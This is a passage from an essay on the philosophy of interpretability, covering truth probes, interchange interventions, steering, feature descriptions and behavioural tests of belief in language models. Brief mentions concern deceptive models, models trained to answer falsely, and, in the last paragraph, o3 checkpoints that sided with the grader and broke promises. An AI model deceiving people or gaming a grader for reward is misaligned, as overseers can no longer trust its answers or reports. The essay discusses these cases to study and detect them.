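Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what else a candidate truth representation must do before it makes sense to compare it with a belief. They propose four standards, which a state can meet to different degrees.

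The state should usually be accurate on subjects where we expect the model to know the answer, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain the model's success. To test this, researchers need claims whose truth is already settled, but the truth of such claims usually coincides with other properties, such as being accepted by scientists or easy to verify online.

**Coherence.** Related statements should get compatible values, and rewording a statement shouldn't change its value. If the state counts "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also count "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent state won't count both "even" and "odd" as true. Coherence isn't enough, since a novel can be coherent without being true. Burns and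 colleagues trained probes to look for coherence, and Levinstein and Herrmann found that those probes also failed to generalise.

**Uniformity.** The same way of reading the state should work for claims about cities, numbers and people. Herrmann and Levinstein include this standard for practical reasons. A model could track truth differently in each subject, but then researchers could not train a probe on settled questions and use it to find out which answers to unsettled ones the model represents as true.

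**Use.** The model should rely on the state to produce its output. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain, rather than a newspaper or an apple, and researchers then push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using the state as a belief about umbrellas. Such tests are harder to design than tests for grammar, because the effect of a belief depends on the model's goal. An honest model and a deceptive one would use accurate beliefs to produce opposite answers.

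Herrmann and Levinstein consider Harding's third criterion redundant here, because any state that represents truth can assign the wrong value to a claim. This is correct if we already know that the state represents truth. But if it might represent common belief instead, errors are the best evidence for deciding, because which activations count as errors depends on what the state represents. A direction that tracked common belief could be accurate on settled questions, fairly coherent, uniform across subjects and useful to the model. To distinguish it from a truth direction, researchers need claims that are well established as false but that most writers accept.

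### Swapping variables between runs

Interventions can test a claim about how a network solves a problem, as well as a claim about one state. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) uses a task with two pairs of items, such as faces. The network must output 1 if both pairs match or neither does, and 0 if only one pair matches. A simple algorithm for this task has three steps:

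1. Set $B_1$ to 1 if the first pair match, and otherwise to 0.
2. Set $B_2$ to 1 if the second pair match, and otherwise to 0.
3. Output 1 if $B_1=B_2$, and otherwise 0.

Suppose researchers think that a certain group of neurons holds $B_2$. They run the network on an input where only the first pair match, so the output is 0. They then copy those neurons' activations from another run where the second pair match. According to the algorithm, the output should change to 1. This is an interchange intervention, like Marks and Tegmark's swap of Toronto for Chicago. Researchers repeat it for many pairs of inputs and calculate how often the network's output agrees with the algorithm's:

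$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{\text{swaps after which network and algorithm agree}}{\text{all swaps}}$$

High accuracy is evidence that the neurons carry information about whether the second pair match and that the network uses this information. The test also makes the idea of misrepresentation useful. If the neurons signal "same" for two different faces, this error can help explain the network's wrong answer.

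In most networks, a variable such as $B_2$ isn't confined to a few neurons. Researchers therefore learn an alignment map $\phi$, which translates activations into new coordinates, and swap the coordinates that stand for the variable:

$$\mathbf{h}'=\phi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}(\phi(\mathbf{h}_1),\phi(\mathbf{h}_2))\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_1$ comes from the run the researchers are changing, $\mathbf{h}_2$ comes from the other run, and $\mathbf{h}'$ is the activation they put back.

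Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can match any network to any algorithm. Their maps also reached 100% accuracy with language models whose weights were still random. The task was to continue sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The untrained models couldn't do this task at all.

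A flexible enough map can make even an untrained network appear to implement an algorithm, because such a network usually gives different inputs different activations. The map can assign each activation whatever values the algorithm requires, then translate the swapped values into an activation that happens to produce the right output. The fit comes from the map, just as a powerful probe can memorise random labels. Newman raised a similar objection to structural correspondence, that almost any structure will fit if there is enough freedom to choose the mapping.

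Researchers can avoid this result by allowing only simple maps, such as rotations of activation space. But this assumes that the network stores its variables in a simple way, and that assumption needs justification. A useful check would be to fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If the copy scores as well as the trained network, the score is not evidence of anything the network learned.

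### Steering and its settings

Steering is a cruder intervention. Researchers strengthen or weaken a feature and read what the model writes. In 2024, Anthropic researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet. They raised one labelled "transit infrastructure" to five times its usual maximum and asked the model for the best way to get to a shop down the street. Without the change, the model suggested walking; with it, the model suggested walking across a bridge.

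Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated this kind of work with publicly available autoencoders for Llama 3.1. They extracted features and used them to steer the model, but the results depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context. They also found it hard to distinguish features with similar themes. Because they had no access to Claude, their replication can't establish how reliable the original features were, but it is a good reason to distrust isolated demonstrations.

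The number of settings matters because a researcher can keep trying until the output looks right. If each of 20 independent settings had a 10% chance of producing a convincing result by accident, the chance that at least one would do so is

$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 88\%$$

A pattern across many features, such as the one Sofroniew and colleagues found across 35 emotion directions, is much stronger evidence than a single example, which could have been chosen because it worked well.

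### Checking descriptions in words

A large autoencoder has too many features for people to label by hand. In the usual solution, which Ronge and colleagues describe, a language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description, such as "coffee". A model then uses the description to predict how strongly the feature will activate on other passages. The correlation between predicted and actual activations is the description's score.

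A description of a feature can score highly while failing on the few cases that matter most for content. Suppose a feature activates on 102 of 1,000 passages, 100 that mention coffee and two that mention coffins. The description "coffee" predicts all but two of the activations, so the correlation is about 0.99. The two exceptions might show that the feature responds to the letters "coff" rather than to the drink, or the feature might represent coffee and be wrong twice. We can't tell which is true from the score, for the same reason that correlation couldn't solve the disjunction problem.

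The score also depends only on what activates the feature, so a description can predict activations well and still be a poor guide to what the feature does. A description of the inputs to Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron would have this problem. Researchers can check for it by writing a description from the inputs, using it to predict the effects of an intervention, and scoring those predictions separately.

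Newer tools have a language model read another model's activations and describe them. The describing model can draw its own conclusions, so it may report something the activation doesn't contain. For instance, it might recognise that an activation concerns Toronto and Canada, work out that the statement is true, and report that the first model believes it. Researchers could test for this by changing the activation only along the truth direction. If the description stayed the same, the describing model was probably relying on its own knowledge of Toronto.

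### Checking models against every theory

Philosophers disagree about how to proceed when no experiment settles the content of a state. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) test language models against five conditions drawn from several theories: a system's states must carry information, affect its behaviour, support recognisable patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from selection. They argue that language models meet all five.

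One of the main examples is Othello-GPT, where probes identified the contents of squares with a 1.7% error rate, interventions changed the predicted moves, and training selected the network for its predictions. If a network satisfies every major theory of representation, we can conclude that it represents something without first deciding which theory is correct.

This strategy works less well for establishing a state's particular content, because theories can agree that the state represents something but disagree about what. In the Great Wall case, one activation counted as correct on some theories and as an error on others. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open exactly what language models represent. On their approach, a researcher could write that a model has internal representations of the world and that the truth direction is a good candidate for one. The researcher could add that this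 direction represents truth rather than common belief only if the theories agreed on that too.

### Representation or memorisation

In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman argues for representations against the rival view that a language model works like a huge table that stores pieces of text and retrieves a likely continuation. Othello is a hard case for this rival view because the game has far too many possible positions for a model to memorise.

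Yetman's positive argument is based on robust behaviour, which persists when circumstances change slightly. A squirrel can reach a bird feeder by many routes. Attributing to it a goal and a sense of where things are explains all of them, whereas a list of its muscle movements would need a new explanation for each route. Similarly, if a model classifies a statement correctly in many phrasings, a single internal state representing the statement's truth explains more than a separate memory for each phrasing.

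Unlike Shea, Yetman doesn't require a representation to make its user successful. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will keep getting lost, but is still using a map. Yetman's account therefore suits models trained to give false answers, since such a model might use its truth direction to find the answer it should avoid.

On Yetman's account, a researcher can claim that a state carries information about whether statements are true and that this information enables the model to classify them across many phrasings. A probe alone could not support that claim. But Yetman deliberately doesn't say whether language models represent the world or only features of text, so an explanation that accounts for the model's behaviour better than memorisation does may still leave open what the states are about.

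### Putting behaviour first

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) think researchers are starting in the wrong place. They point out that a probe for truth might instead be detecting what experts believe or what seems reasonable. They also doubt that probes could distinguish belief from acceptance, which is treating a claim as a basis for action without necessarily believing it. A lawyer, for example, may accept a client's innocence in court but not at home. Because acceptance changes with the practical stakes, whereas belief is supposed to change with the evidence, they want researchers to vary the stakes and the evidence separately and observe what the model does.

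Smolin and Wilder (2026) ran a test of roughly this kind in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a party game, and social science experiments with unknown results. They used 16 prompts for each case, some to ask for a probability, some to ask for a decision, and some to offer a bet at stated odds.

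If a model has a stable belief about a case, one number $z$ between 0 and 1 should predict all its answers. Smolin and Wilder assumed that the probability of choosing "yes" on prompt $j$ follows

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{yes}_j\mid z)=\alpha_j+\beta_j\,\text{logit}(z)$$

where $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ allow for differences between prompts. They inferred $z$ from a model's answers to some prompts and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put the actual answers in the right order 80–95% of the time. Weaker models did much worse.

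The prompts included different odds and costs, so this is some evidence that the stronger models have stable beliefs about these cases. It is weaker evidence about other contexts, because a conversation can change what a model treats as true, as it did with the chakras. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's estimates changed as it reasoned.

A researcher who puts behaviour first could write that a model acts as if it believes a patient has kidney disease. A claim about a direction would need a further experiment to test whether interventions on that direction change the model's answers to all 16 prompts as a change in $z$ predicts. Such an experiment would combine both methods, and Friedman and Duede accept that internal tools have a role. But behavioural tests have trouble ruling out the same rival interpretations that probes do. A model that tracks common belief will behave like one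 that tracks truth until the tests include a question that people commonly get wrong.

### Content as a useful label

Frances Egan, a philosopher of cognitive science, takes a deflationary view of content. She separates the mathematical function a mechanism computes from the everyday content scientists attribute to it. For example, a theory of vision might describe a mechanism that calculates how sharply brightness changes across an image. Scientists also say the mechanism represents edges, because in our surroundings such changes often occur at the edges of objects. Egan considers the second description a gloss that shows how the calculation helps an animal see, and that scientists choose partly for explanatory purposes.

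For Egan, a full theory of the truth direction would describe how the network calculates an activation's position along the direction and how that position changes the probabilities of TRUE and FALSE. "Truth" is a label that helps readers understand why the calculation is useful for answering questions. A polling firm might reasonably prefer the label "common belief". Egan's view allows both labels, and neither the firm nor the researcher has to discover which one gives the direction's real content.

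On this view, some labels predict results badly, so the choice of label isn't arbitrary. "Probable text" is a poor label for Marks and Tegmark's direction, because truth didn't match probability in their negated statements and the direction tracked truth. But when two labels fit all the results equally well, there is no further fact about which is correct. Someone who takes this view can write "we call this the truth direction because it separates true from false statements in these tests and changes the model's answers", but they have to say what they are using the model for before they can treat the Great Wall activation as an error.

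This position suits an engineer who only wants to improve answers. It is less helpful to someone who wants a lie detector, which has to work on new claims, because the two labels imply different predictions about those claims. The disagreement is therefore about more than word choice, and an experiment may be able to settle it.

### From concepts to propositional attitudes

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that even a correct label for every feature would leave out much of what people want to know. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model might be representing the instruction to kill humans or the instruction not to. Researchers therefore need to know the whole proposition. They also need to know the system's attitude to it, since believing that a war has started is different from wanting one to start.

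Chalmers proposes a long-term goal called thought logging, a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes. An entry might read "judges that Toronto is in Canada, with a confidence of 0.97". The truth direction could supply the number, but the log would also require a way to identify which city and country the model had connected, and in which order. Activations would not be enough for a complete log. They would encode the attitudes that are active at a given time, but Chalmers distinguishes these from lasting attitudes, which the weights would encode.

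These attitudes need not involve a mind. Chalmers suggests that even a thermostat may represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70. Both states concern the room's temperature, but the first is supposed to match it and the second to change it. A probe for "temperature" might detect both states without distinguishing between them.

The difference matters for the o3 checkpoints that sided with the grader. A feature labelled "grader rewards finishing the task" could be part of an accurate belief about the grader, which an honest model might also have. To predict a broken promise, researchers would also need to know whether the model aimed to earn the reward. They could test this by changing what the model believes the grader rewards and checking whether its actions follow, as Højmark and colleagues did, while also tracing which internal states carry the effect.
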